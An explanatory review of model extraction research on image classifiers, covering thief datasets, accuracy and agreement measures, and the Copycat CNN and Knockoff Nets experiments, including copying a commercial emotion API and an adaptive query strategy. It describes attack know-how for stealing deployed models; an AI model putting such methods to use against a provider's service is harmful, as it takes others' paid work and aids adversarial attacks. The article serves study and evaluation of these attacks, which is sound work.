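# Thief datasets for model extraction: related images, unrelated images and synthetic images as queries

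## What is a thief dataset, and how is a copied model judged?

Model extraction, also known as model stealing, is an attack on machine learning models that outsiders can use but cannot inspect. The attacker sends inputs to the victim model, collects its outputs and uses them to train a second model, the copy, to behave the same way. The thief dataset is the collection of inputs the attacker draws from. It may contain images similar to those the victim was trained on, unrelated images or synthetic images.

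Research on copying the behaviour of machine learning models has concentrated on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on the subject, 47 of which deal with image classifiers.

### From query to copy

Suppose a company has built a classifier that recognises 200 species of bird and sells access to it over the internet. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run platforms for selling models this way. Customers typically pay per query and see only their inputs and the model's outputs (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*).

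To copy the bird classifier, the attacker gathers images, sends some or all of them to the victim, records each answer with its image, and trains the copy on the recorded pairs. Standard training adjusts the copy's parameters until its answers on those images are close to the victim's. The copy can have a different internal design from the victim, as long as it accepts the same kind of input and returns answers in the same form (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber's 2023 survey, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*).

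The images' original labels are irrelevant. In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) discard them and use the victim's outputs, which they call "stolen labels". If the bird classifier is sent a photograph of a teapot, it labels the teapot as a bird species because it can only output bird species, and the copy is trained to give the photograph the same label.

Models are worth copying because they are expensive to make. *Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2021), a longer journal version of the same work, lists the costs of collecting and annotating data, computing power, and experts. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites 61,000 dollars for one training run of a Google model with 340 million parameters, and adds that the search for a good design often costs more than the final run.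 It also distinguishes between two motives for copying a model. Some attackers want to have the bird classifier without paying for it, perhaps to sell a rival service. Others copy it for reconnaissance. They can examine every parameter of the copy, which makes it easier to construct adversarial examples (inputs with small alterations that cause a model to misclassify them), and many of these will also fool the victim.

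An attacker normally cannot get the victim's own training data, which would be the obvious material for training a copy. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, assume that the format of inputs and outputs is public but the training data are secret. Owners have good reason to keep the data secret, since anyone with the labelled images could train a competing model directly. In one attack that Jagielski and colleagues describe, the victim was trained on a billion proprietary images, while the attacker had part of a public set of 1.3 million.

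Studies differ on what else the attacker knows. Correia-Silva and colleagues think it fair to assume that the attacker at least knows the victim model's field, for instance that the model identifies dog breeds. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the attacker doesn't know what the service is for or what its classes mean.

### Three sources of queries

In-domain data are real data of the kind the victim learned from. For the bird classifier, they would be photographs of birds, which the attacker might take or download. The attacker doesn't need to label the photographs, because the victim identifies the species. Jagielski and colleagues consider it natural to assume that an attacker can obtain suitable images, because someone who wants the classifier for private use presumably has pictures to classify.

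Out-of-domain data are also real images, but they were collected without regard to the victim's task. An attacker might query the bird classifier with street scenes, furniture and dogs. Many experiments take such images from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs whose most common version has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes.

Synthetic data come from a procedure or a generative model. They range from images of random pixels to a generated image of a sparrow that looks like a photograph. An attack that uses synthetic queries and no real data is called data-free. For example, in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Maini and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to produce inputs on which the victim and the copy disagree.

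In the ActiveThief paper, Pal and colleagues use the term "thief dataset" for the data an attacker must find in place of the secret dataset. They sort the candidates into problem-domain, natural non-problem-domain and synthetic non-problem-domain data. Other groups make similar distinctions under other names.

| Kind of data | Pal and colleagues | Correia-Silva and colleagues | Oliynyk and colleagues |
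|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Problem domain (PD) | Problem domain (PD) | Original data; problem domain (PD) |
| Out-of-domain | Natural non-problem domain (NNPD) | Non-problem domain (NPD), "random natural images" | Non-problem domain (NPD) |
| Synthetic | Synthetic non-problem domain (SNPD) | No category | Artificial data |

The categories do not match exactly. Oliynyk and colleagues separate the victim's actual training data ("original") from other data of the same kind. Pal and colleagues limit their synthetic category to random samples from standard probability distributions, which they expected to help an attacker little, whereas "artificial data" also includes the output of generative models. This difference has grown as image generators have improved. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) used a generator to imitate images from the victim's own domain, which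 the term "non-problem domain" describes poorly.

The collection also has several names. The Copycat papers use "fake dataset", *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) uses "transfer set", and the 2023 survey adds "attacker set", "proxy data" and "surrogate dataset". Strictly, a transfer set consists of images that already have the victim's answers attached. The thief dataset of Pal and colleagues is the pool from which the attacker chooses, and it can contain many more images than the attacker queries.

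Researchers have studied some sources more than others. In a sample of 44 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues found non-problem-domain data in 49%, original data in 33%, artificial data in 27% and problem-domain data in 18%, with some papers using several kinds. They consider the 18% strangely low, since anyone can now easily collect pictures on a chosen subject.

There is no sharp line between related and unrelated images. Orekondy and colleagues express relatedness as the percentage of the victim's classes that also occur in the attacker's collection:

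overlap = 100 × |K ∩ Z| / |K|

Here K is the set of the victim's classes and Z is the set of classes in the collection. For ImageNet, the overlap was 42% with a victim that sorts pictures into 256 kinds of object, 15% with one for indoor scenes, 1% with one for 200 bird species, and zero with one that grades diabetic eye disease. The measure is crude, because a collection of ten thousand bird pictures, none of them from the 200 species, would score zero with the bird victim even though the pictures show many of the same features, such as beaks and feathers.

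Oliynyk and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to classify the 47 papers on image classifiers. If a researcher trains the victim on one half of a public dataset and queries it with the other half, some would call the queries original data and others would call them problem-domain data. When a supposedly unrelated collection shares classes with the victim's task, some researchers remove those classes, while others keep them and report the overlap. "Data-free" also has two meanings, because some attacks described that way use a generator trained on real photographs. The attackers in two experiments with "unrelated" images may therefore have had quite different data available.

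### Conditions that affect the result

The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker sends to the victim. It matters because providers charge for queries or limit them. Published figures may overstate how many queries were needed, since Oliynyk and colleagues could usually find only the upper limit that a study had set, and the copy may have stopped improving well before reaching it. They recommend counting images that the victim labels only to check the copy's progress. They also consider the number of queries relative to the size of the victim's training set, because 10,000 queries is a lot for a model trained on 5,000 images but very few for one trained on a billion.

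Victim models also differ in what they return for each query. A top-1 label gives only the most likely class, such as "house sparrow". A probability vector gives a number for every class, perhaps 0.70 for house sparrow, 0.25 for tree sparrow and 0.05 spread over the other 198 species. The copy can learn from this vector that the victim treats the two sparrows as similar. Oliynyk and colleagues report that, in the sample of 44 papers, every paper that compared the two kinds of answer found that probabilities gave better copies. Some companies return only the label.

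A pretrained model starts from weights already trained on another dataset. A copy that starts from ImageNet weights can already pick out edges, textures and many kinds of object before the first query, so part of its final accuracy comes from that earlier training rather than from the victim. Correia-Silva and colleagues recommend a starting model close to the victim's field if one exists, and otherwise a general one. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues examined, 29 do not mention how the copy started, nine trained it from scratch, seven used pretrained weights and two tried both.

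The training itself resembles knowledge distillation, a technique for compressing a model that one already has. A large "teacher" model labels data, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce its outputs. Correia-Silva and colleagues trace the method from Bucilă and colleagues, who trained a network on another model's raw scores, to Hinton and colleagues, who introduced a temperature T into the step that turns the raw scores a into probabilities p:

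p_i = exp(a_i / T) / Σ_j exp(a_j / T)

With raw scores of 5, 3 and 0 for three species, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01 at temperature T = 1, and about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15 at T = 4. The higher temperature enlarges the differences among the unlikely classes, which would otherwise have little effect on the student's training.

In ordinary distillation, the student has the correct labels, the teacher's raw scores and images from the teacher's field. Orekondy and colleagues stress that their attacker has none of these. Lacking the raw scores matters less if the victim returns full probability vectors, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same softened values that the raw scores would. Jagielski and colleagues define distillation with this formula. It doesn't work if the victim returns only a top-1 label. If the attacker could query with the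 victim's own training images, extraction would be distillation at T = 1 without the correct labels.

### Accuracy and agreement

Researchers usually judge a copy on the victim's own test set, which holds images that neither model saw in training. A real attacker would not have it. Write f for the victim, g for the copy, and y for the correct label of a test image x. The usual measures are then:

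accuracy of the copy = (test images with g(x) = y) / (all test images)

relative accuracy = (accuracy of the copy) / (accuracy of the victim)

agreement = (test images with g(x) = f(x)) / (all test images)

Many papers call agreement "fidelity". Relative accuracy is useful because a copy's accuracy has to be judged against the victim's. An accuracy of 84% is poor if the victim reaches 99% but excellent if it reaches 85%.

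Suppose the victim and the copy both classify 100 test photographs of birds. The victim is right on 90, the copy on 84, and both are right on 82. That leaves 8 that only the victim gets right, 2 that only the copy gets right, and 8 that both get wrong. On 4 of those last 8, they give the same wrong species. The copy's relative accuracy is 84/90, or about 0.93, and its agreement with the victim is (82 + 4)/100, or 86%.

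Two models' accuracy scores only loosely determine how often they agree. If they score 90% and 84% on 100 images, they could agree on as few as 74 or as many as 94, depending on where their errors fall. Which measure matters more depends on the attacker's purpose. Jagielski and colleagues observe that accuracy and agreement conflict as goals whenever the victim makes mistakes, since a faithful copy should repeat them and an accurate one should not. The two photographs that only the copy gets right are a gain for a thief but defects in a copy meant for reconnaissance. Agreement has the practical advantage of needing no correct labels, so anyone with access to both models can compute it on any images.

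Copies tend to reproduce a victim's correct answers much better than its errors. In the example, the copy matches 82 of the victim's 90 correct answers but only 4 of its 10 wrong ones. Oliynyk and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments and concluded that high agreement is easier to reach when the victim is more accurate. Agreement of 86% is therefore less impressive against a victim with 99% accuracy than against one with 87%.

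Some studies also report transferability, the share of adversarial examples built using the copy that fool the victim too. These figures are hard to compare because the largest permitted alteration to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 in the 12 papers where Oliynyk and colleagues looked up the settings.

Relative accuracy has a weakness of its own, which shows when there are few classes. A model that guesses blindly among 200 equally common species is right 0.5% of the time. One that guesses between two classes is right half the time, and next to a victim with 90% accuracy it has a relative accuracy of 0.56, although it has learned nothing. Subtracting chance from both scores removes the free points:

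chance-corrected ratio = (copy − chance) / (victim − chance)

Subtracting chance accuracy from both the copy's and the victim's accuracy gives a blind guesser a score of zero. With 200 classes, a copy at 84% and a victim at 90% give 83.5/89.5, or 0.93, so the correction changes almost nothing. With two classes, the same accuracies give 34/40, or 0.85. The victims in Knockoff Nets cover much of this range, with chance accuracy of about 0.5% for the bird species and 20% for the five grades of eye disease.

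If the classes are unequal in size, chance should be the score for always naming the most common class. For example, if 80% of the test photographs show pigeons, a model that always answers "pigeon" is right on 80% of them, so chance is 80%. The ratio becomes unstable when the victim does little better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Agreement also has to be compared with a baseline, because two models can agree without any copying. When there are only two classes, models that both misclassify an image must give the same wrong answer, which raises their agreement. The baseline is lower with ten classes. Pal and colleagues trained a copy on random noise, and it agreed with a ten-class victim on 10.62% of test images, about the rate expected from random guessing.

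## What did the Copycat study find when it compared related and unrelated images?

Early experiments on copying models mostly queried the victim model with the kind of input it was built for. In 2018, Correia-Silva and colleagues tested whether photographs of any subject could be used to copy a model. Other researchers had already produced abstract patterns that mean nothing to people but that a neural network assigns to a class with near certainty. Correia-Silva and colleagues reasoned that, since a network confidently classifies images far outside the range of its training pictures, a copy might learn a task from those classifications without seeing any pictures related to it.

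### Five networks for each task

The Copycat study used three tasks: recognising seven facial expressions, sorting photographs into nine kinds of object, and deciding whether a satellite picture shows a pedestrian crossing. For each task, it trained five networks with the same design, a widely used image classifier called VGG-16.

In the face task, the victim was trained on five collections of labelled faces. A baseline network was trained on a sixth collection, KDEF, with its correct labels and without using the victim, so it represents what someone with a small dataset could build alone. The other three networks were copies, all trained with the victim's answers as labels. The first copy was trained on the KDEF pictures and the second on unrelated photographs. The third was the second copy after further training on the KDEF pictures. A seventh collection, CK+, was used only for testing.

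The other tasks followed the same plan. The object victim was trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs, and its in-domain images came from STL-10, a similar set. The crossing victim was trained on satellite images of Europe, and its in-domain images showed America and Asia.

The study used the same set of unrelated images for every task, with 3,297,259 from ImageNet and 123,403 from COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday scenes. For the face task, the authors converted these images to greyscale because most of the face collections were grey and colour images had lowered the copy's accuracy by about 2%.

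The victim models returned only top-1 labels, but the copies all started from pretrained weights. The object and crossing tasks used ImageNet weights, and the face task used weights from a model trained to recognise people by their faces.

### Results with correct and stolen labels

The table gives each victim's accuracy, averaged over classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The other columns show accuracy relative to the victim's.

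| Task | Victim's accuracy | Baseline, correct labels | Copy, unrelated images | Copy, in-domain images | Copy, unrelated then in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions | 88.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| Objects | 95.3% | 86.2% | 98.6% | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| Satellite crossings | 95.8% | 96.9% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Microsoft's emotion API | 35.1% | not reported | 97.3% | 100.8% | 99.2% |

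The baseline and the in-domain copy were trained on the same images, the baseline with correct labels and the copy with the victim's labels, which included mistakes. The copy was more accurate in all three tasks, scoring 83.4% against 82.5% for faces, 90.0% against 82.1% for objects and 94.9% against 92.8% for crossings. Correia-Silva and colleagues concluded that imitating the victim's predictions may matter more than having a small set of correct labels.

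The test images probably explain part of the gain. The object and crossing victim networks were tested on pictures from the same source as their training data. Their labels could therefore carry information about CIFAR-10 or European streets that the correct labels of other pictures could not. In the face task, the test faces came from a collection that no network had trained on, and the gain was only 0.9 points.

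Another likely reason is how the authors enlarged their in-domain sets, by adding cropped, rotated, blurred and otherwise distorted versions of each picture. The baseline kept the original label for every version, but the victim labelled each version separately, which gave the copy more information about where one class ends and the next begins.

Unrelated images clearly beat in-domain images only in the object task, where the copy trained on unrelated images scored 94.0% and the in-domain copy scored 90.0%. In the crossing task, the two copies were 0.1 points apart. In the face task, the in-domain copy led by 0.4 points, or about five of the 1,236 test photographs. That gap is too small to show which source is better, because the copies' relative accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.32 points when the authors later copied three separately trained victim models for the face task.

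Using both sources helped greatly with faces, where accuracy rose from 83.0% to 87.4%. It made almost no difference in the other two tasks.

### The test on Microsoft's emotion API

The fourth victim was Microsoft's Emotion API, a commercial service that took a photograph and the position of a face in it, and returned the emotion it detected. Correia-Silva and colleagues reused the images from the face task and marked the whole of each image as a face, even if it showed no person. The service could also return "contempt", but they ignored this label because it appeared fewer than 60 times in 3.42 million images.

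Labeling the 3,420,662 unrelated images cost $342.07, at ten cents per thousand queries, and took almost four days. Labeling the 65,660 in-domain images cost $6.57 and took under two hours. The in-domain images also gave a slightly better copy, with 100.8% of the API's accuracy against 97.3%, so an attacker who already had some pictures of faces would have wasted money on the unrelated images.

The high relative accuracies are measured against an API that recognised only 35.1% of the test expressions. The baseline from the face task, trained on KDEF with correct labels, scored 82.5% on the same faces. Anyone with those labelled photographs could have built a far better model for this test without querying the API.

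Such a low score also makes it hard to tell whether the copy imitated the API, because the Copycat study reports accuracy, not agreement. In the object task, the two accuracies mean that the models agree on at least 89.3% of the images, but models that score 35.1% and 34.1% could agree on nearly all the images or on none.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

In the face and API experiments, the unrelated set was 52 times as large as the in-domain set, and the gap was even wider when counted in original photographs. According to Correia-Silva's 2023 doctoral thesis, the 65,660 face images came from only 980 photographs, each present in 67 versions, and the 269,100 in-domain object images came from 11,700 photographs. The unrelated set therefore had about 3,500 pictures for every original face photograph and about 290 for every original object photograph. Because the experiments compared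 a large, varied collection with a small, repetitive one, they do not show which source works better per query.

Some of the "unrelated" images were related. The object victim recognised aeroplanes, birds, cars, cats, deer, dogs, horses, ships and trucks, and ImageNet has many images of these. A later repeat of the object experiment, reported in the thesis, excluded every ImageNet class that might overlap with the nine, which removed about 26.5% of the images. If the share was similar in the original collection, that collection included about 900,000 relevant images, more than three times as many as the in-domain set.

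The overlap mattered little. When other ImageNet pictures replaced the removed ones, the copy's relative accuracy fell by 1.13 points at 100,000 queries and by 0.6 points at 500,000. This is good evidence that the queries do not need to show the victim's classes. However, the copies started from ImageNet weights, which had already been trained on labelled cats, dogs and trucks, so the test does not show that a copy can do without such pictures altogether. The thesis reports no similar test for faces, although ImageNet and COCO both contain many pictures of people.

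In the face task, the copy trained on unrelated images was also built on a face-recognition model. Its 93.7% result shows that the attacker needed no face pictures as queries, but it is little evidence of how well an attacker without a face model would do.

The tasks also had few classes, a limitation that the authors acknowledge. Since they average accuracy over classes, blind guessing scores 50% on the crossings and 14.3% on the seven expressions, even if some classes are larger than others. Subtracting chance gives these ratios for the copies trained on unrelated images:

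satellite crossings: (95.0 − 50) / (95.8 − 50) = 0.983

emotion API: (34.1 − 14.3) / (35.1 − 14.3) = 0.952

The ratios for the in-domain copies are 0.980 and 1.014. The correction barely changes the crossing result, because the victim's accuracy was far above chance. For the API, it widens the gap between the sources from 3.5 to about 6 points, but that gap still comes from a difference of only 1.3 points in accuracy.

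### What the journal version changed

Correia-Silva and colleagues addressed some of these objections in the 2021 version, published in *Pattern Recognition*. They dropped the satellite crossings, kept the faces and objects, and added five tasks, including one with 101 classes of human action. They also removed duplicates from the unrelated collection, which left 3,088,392 images, about a tenth fewer than before.

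The attacker also had less inside knowledge. Image classifiers often subtract the average training image from each input, and the new attacker, unlike the 2018 one, did not know this average.

The third change was in how the authors balanced the classes. Victim models label unrelated images very unevenly. In one run in the thesis, a face victim assigned 404,910 of 500,000 ImageNet images to a single expression and only 1,406 to another. In 2018, the authors tried to correct the class proportions by discarding over 40% of the images, but this did not help. In the journal version, they evened out the classes by repeating images from the rare ones and dropping images from the common ones.

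The table shows the new relative accuracies, ordered by each task's average number of different in-domain images per class. These averages are calculated from the image counts in the thesis and exclude distorted versions of images.

| Task | Classes | In-domain images per class | Copy, in-domain images | Copy, unrelated images | Copy, unrelated then in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 30 | 69 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
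| Facial expressions | 7 | 140 | 93.8% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Human actions | 101 | 321 (video frames) | 58.3% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Objects | 9 | 1,300 | 94.4% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| House numbers | 10 | 2,603 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 5,500 | 94.5% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 9,800 | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Copies trained on unrelated images now did better than in-domain copies in all seven tasks, and the task with 101 actions shows that the method also works with many classes. But the size of the lead depends largely on how poor the in-domain set was. The action images were frames from what appear to be two video clips per action, so the 321 frames in each class were mostly near-repeats. The two low in-domain scores came from this task and the traffic signs. Where the in-domain set had thousands of different pictures per class, the copies reached 94.5% to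 98.7%.

For faces, the copy trained on unrelated images improved from 93.7% to 98.1%, while the in-domain copy barely changed. The more even spread of labels is a plausible cause, since it matters most for images that the victim sorts so unevenly. But the authors made several changes at once and did not test them separately.

### Fewer queries and higher prices

The journal version also varied the number of unrelated images, which gives a rough idea of how much the size advantage mattered. Most accuracy curves flattened at about 100,000 images, but the curve for human actions flattened at about a million. Adding in-domain images afterwards let some copies reach their plateau with fewer unrelated images.

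The authors' cost estimates show the differences between tasks more clearly. They count an attack as successful if the copy passes 90% relative accuracy, and budget 100,000 unrelated images for objects, digits and traffic signs but 500,000 for the other four tasks. In the face task, the in-domain copy reached 93.8% with 65,660 queries, so pictures of faces were probably several times as useful per query as unrelated pictures.

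Copying the emotion API took even more images. Copies trained on its outputs reached 90.3% of its accuracy with one million unrelated images, 96.2% with 1.5 million and 96.4% with three million. Microsoft had raised the price from $0.10 to $1.00 per thousand queries, so the copy trained on one million images cost about $1,000.

Correia-Silva and colleagues then calculated how much a provider would have to charge to make copying not worthwhile, assuming an attack is worthwhile if the queries cost less than labelling a training set of the victim's size. Labelling the 55,629 face images would cost about $1,900 at Google's rates, so an attacker making 500,000 queries would break even at $3.80 per thousand, nearly four times Microsoft's price. For the human actions, the break-even price is $90.15 per thousand.

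These prices would deter only an attacker who uses unrelated images. An attacker with in-domain face images needs 65,660 queries, so the provider would have to charge about $29 per thousand to bring the bill to $1,900.

### What the copies learned, and where the method failed

The Copycat study also copied the VGG-16 victims into AlexNet, an older and weaker design. The copies reached 78.0% of the victim's accuracy on human actions, 83.7% on facial expressions and at least 91% on the rest. Much of the loss came from AlexNet itself, since the copies reached at least 92.9% of the accuracy of AlexNet networks trained on the victims' own data with correct labels.

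To see whether the copies had learned more than a set of matching answers, the authors drew heatmaps of the parts of each image that most influenced the decision. For faces, both victim and copy relied on the areas around the mouth and eyes. The thesis measured how similar the heatmaps were, using a second network trained on the victim's own data for comparison. For actions, digits, expressions and traffic signs, the copies' heatmaps resembled the victim's about as closely as the second network's did. This was not so for objects, pedestrians and house numbers, though the copies' heatmaps still correlated positively with the victim's.

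The same method failed with images of random pixels. Correia-Silva and colleagues sent three million of them to each victim. The pedestrian victim assigned them all to one of its two classes, and the action victim used only five of its 101 classes. A copy cannot learn a class without examples of it. The researchers warn that natural photographs could also leave a class without examples, because the victim in some untested task might never assign one of its labels to them.

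## What did Knockoff Nets find when the overlap with the victim's task varied?

The Copycat study sent one collection of unrelated photographs to every victim. In Knockoff Nets, Orekondy and colleagues compared four collections, ranging from the victim's own training images to photographs that share no class with its task. Their attack is now a common baseline for new methods.

### Four victims and four collections

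All four victims were ResNet-34 models, which are 34-layer image classifiers, and their training started from ImageNet weights. The first recognised 256 kinds of object. The second distinguished 200 bird species and was trained on only about 30 photographs of each. The third sorted pictures into 67 kinds of indoor scene, such as gyms and casinos. The fourth graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on a five-step scale.

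The attacker did not know the training data, the victim's design or the meaning of its classes, but received a full probability vector for each query. In the main experiments the copy was also a ResNet-34 with ImageNet weights. Training minimised the cross-entropy between the two models' answers:

loss = − Σ_k p_k log q_k

Here p_k is the victim's probability for class k and q_k is the copy's.

The first collection was the victim's own training set, used as a reference point. The second was a pool of 2.2 million images that combined the training sets of all four victims with two public collections, ImageNet and about 550,000 Flickr photographs from OpenImages. The third and fourth were those two public collections on their own. Orekondy and colleagues drew 60,000 images at random from each of the last three collections. The table gives the copies' accuracy, with relative accuracy in brackets.

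| Victim | Class overlap with ImageNet | Class overlap with OpenImages | Victim's accuracy | Copy, victim's training images | Copy, mixed pool | Copy, ImageNet | Copy, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 42% | 44% | 78.8% | 82.6% (1.05) | 76.6% (0.97) | 75.4% (0.96) | 73.6% (0.93) |
| Birds | 1% | 0.5% | 76.5% | 70.3% (0.92) | 68.3% (0.89) | 68.0% (0.89) | 65.6% (0.86) |
| Indoor scenes | 15% | 6% | 74.9% | 74.4% (0.99) | 68.3% (0.91) | 66.5% (0.89) | 69.9% (0.93) |
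| Eye disease | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 54.3% (0.93) | 48.9% (0.84) | 47.7% (0.82) | 47.0% (0.81) |

The eye-disease result looks better than it is. Its test set has 200 scans of each grade, so blind guessing scores 20%. Subtracting chance gives:

(47.7 − 20) / (58.1 − 20) = 0.73

For the other three victims, the correction changes the ImageNet figures by less than 0.01, so the eye-disease copy was clearly the worst of the four. Its victim was wrong on 42% of the scans.

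The victim's own training images were far more effective per query. For the bird victim, about 6,000 of these images produced a better copy than 60,000 ImageNet images. The copy of the object victim even outperformed the victim when trained on the victim's images. Orekondy and colleagues attribute this to the probability vectors, which discourage a model from fitting its training labels too closely.

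The mixed pool barely tests partial overlap, because random drawing mostly missed the relevant images. Of 60,000 images drawn from 2.2 million, only about 160 would have come from the bird victim's training set and about 930 from the eye victim's. As one would expect with so few, the results resemble those for ImageNet.

### The reproduction

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Buse Atli and colleagues repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet pictures and added two victims, one that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign and one that recognises the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

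| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Relative accuracy | In the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 74.6% | 72.2% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Birds | 77.2% | 70.9% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Eye disease | 71.1% | 53.5% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Traffic signs | 98.1% | 94.8% | 0.97 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 0.93 | not tested |

The object and bird results held up. The eye-disease copy did worse than the original, which the authors attribute to differences between the two victims' answers to the queries. They also used a different test set, of 21,278 scans. The chance-corrected ratio would be 0.66 if the five grades were equally common in that set, and lower otherwise.

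*Stealing Complex DNN Models*, an earlier poster by the same group (Atli, Szyller and colleagues), lists the attack's weak points as the shared pretraining of victim and copy, the overlap between the victim's data and ImageNet, and the need for full probability vectors. It also notes that the victim sorts the queries very unevenly into its classes.

### Does class overlap explain the results?

In the first table, the share of the victim's classes that also appear in the query dataset is a poor predictor of how well the copy performs. ImageNet contains 1% of the bird victim's classes and 15% of the indoor victim's, yet both copies reached 0.89. The indoor copy did better with OpenImages, which contains fewer of the indoor victim's classes than ImageNet does.

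The problem comes partly from how the overlap was counted. Orekondy and colleagues matched classes by hand, counting a match if the two labels meant the same thing or if the attacker's label was a kind of the victim's, as a Maltese is a kind of dog. ImageNet's "hummingbird" class did not count as a match for the three hummingbird species in the bird task, because its label does not distinguish between them.

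The researchers also split the object and indoor classes into those that appeared in the attacker's collection and those that did not. The copies did better on the seen classes, but their performance on the unseen ones was still above 70% for both victims. For indoor scenes, this figure is probably a percentage of the victim's accuracy, since no copy trained on ImageNet or OpenImages scored above 70.2% over all classes. Some of the errors on unseen classes were near misses. For example, one copy had no Homer Simpson class among its queries, and when shown a picture of him it gave a probability of 0.42 to Superman and 0.40 to Homer Simpson.

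The traffic-sign result in the reproduction is stronger evidence against overlap as the main explanation. According to Atli and colleagues, ImageNet shares no labels with the traffic-sign task, but the copy reached 0.97.

In another experiment, Orekondy and colleagues varied the overlap by keeping 1%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the victim's images in the mixed pool, and then the same percentages of its classes. With random drawing, the copies' accuracy stayed about the same at every level of overlap. This doesn't show that relatedness is irrelevant, because the experiment could hardly have shown a difference. It used at most 20,000 queries, and even with the complete pool only about 55 of them would have been bird training photographs.

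A large collection of real images can still produce inaccurate copies. When Atli and colleagues queried the other four victims with retinal scans, the copies' accuracies fell to between 3.9% and 41.9%. The scans all look much alike, whereas ImageNet and OpenImages cover hundreds of subjects. This fits Orekondy and colleagues' view that the attacker needs a large and diverse collection, but that the choice of collection matters little.

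Even ImageNet covers some classes poorly. The CIFAR-10 victim labelled relatively few of the 100,000 queries "horse" or "deer", and these were the copy's weakest classes relative to the victim. The copy recognised 79% of horses, compared with the victim's 96%. The poster reports worse cases from an earlier attack on the traffic-sign victim, where the copy got every example of two signs wrong, although the victim recognised 99% of one and 94% of the other.

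### Using the victim's answers to choose images

Drawing images at random may waste queries, for instance by sending thousands of dog pictures to a bird classifier. Orekondy and colleagues therefore also tested an adaptive strategy, in which the attacker uses the victim's answers to help choose the next queries.

Knockoff Nets treats the choice of which image category to query from as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces many machines with unknown payouts and must divide the coins between trying new machines and returning to those that have paid well. Here the machines are categories in the attacker's collection, and the coins are queries.

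The strategy needs a category label for each of the attacker's images, though the labels need not correspond to the victim's classes. It arranges the categories in a tree. For ImageNet, the researchers grouped the 1,000 classes into 30 clusters by visual similarity, as measured by a neural network. For the mixed pool, the main branches were the source datasets. Each branch has a score H, initially set so that every category is equally likely to be chosen.

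Each round has four steps:

1. The program starts at the root of the tree and picks a branch at random, with probability π(z) = exp(H(z)) / Σ exp(H(z′)), where the sum runs over the branches at that fork. It repeats this until it reaches a category, from which it draws four images.
2. It sends the images to the victim and trains the copy on the answers.
3. It calculates a reward r from the answers.
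4. It compares r with r̄, the average reward of the last 25 rounds, and adjusts the scores along the path:

H(z) ← H(z) + α (r − r̄)(1 − π(z)) for the branch it picked

H(z′) ← H(z′) − α (r − r̄) π(z′) for the other branches at that fork

The step size α is one divided by the number of times the program has picked the branch, so early results count most. Suppose it picks a branch for the first time, with probability 0.10, and the reward is 0.3 above average. That branch's score rises by 0.27, and the score of a neighbour with the same probability falls by 0.03. (Orekondy and colleagues print a plus sign in the second formula, but the standard gradient bandit algorithm, which they cite, has a minus.)

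The reward can have up to three parts:

certainty = p_first − p_second

diversity = Σ_k max(0, p_k − p̄_k)

loss = cross-entropy between the victim's answer and the copy's

Certainty is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, for instance 0.45 if they are 0.70 and 0.25. A large gap suggests that the image resembles the victim's training data. Diversity compares the probability of each class with its recent average p̄_k, which favours images from classes that have been rare in recent answers. Without it, the program might keep drawing from one high-scoring category. The loss is high for images on which the copy does not yet imitate the victim. The program rescales all three to between 0 and 1 before adding them. After the last query, the attacker retrains the copy on all the answers.

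The researchers used certainty alone for the mixed pool and all three parts for ImageNet and OpenImages, because these choices had worked best. The table shows accuracy at 60,000 queries, first with random drawing and then with the adaptive strategy.

| Collection | Objects | Birds | Indoor scenes | Eye disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pool | 76.6% → 82.7% | 68.3% → 74.7% | 68.3% → 76.3% | 48.9% → 48.3% |
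| ImageNet | 75.4% → 76.2% | 68.0% → 69.7% | 66.5% → 69.9% | 47.7% → 44.6% |
| OpenImages | 73.6% → 74.2% | 65.6% → 70.1% | 69.9% → 70.2% | 47.0% → 47.7% |

The strategy helped most in the mixed pool. The bird copy reached 68.3% with 10,000 queries, whereas random drawing had needed 60,000. This was because the program found the victim's own training images, drawing mainly from the bird dataset for roughly the first 2,000 rounds, or 8,000 queries. When those photographs ran out, it moved on to related categories such as ostriches and less obvious ones such as jaguars. An attacker would rarely have a collection that contains the victim's training set, let alone one in which that set forms a separate branch.

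Still, the final 74.7% is higher than the 70.3% achieved with the bird training images alone, so the other 50,000 or so images evidently helped. Similarly, in Copycat's face task, combining unrelated photographs with faces gave the best copy.

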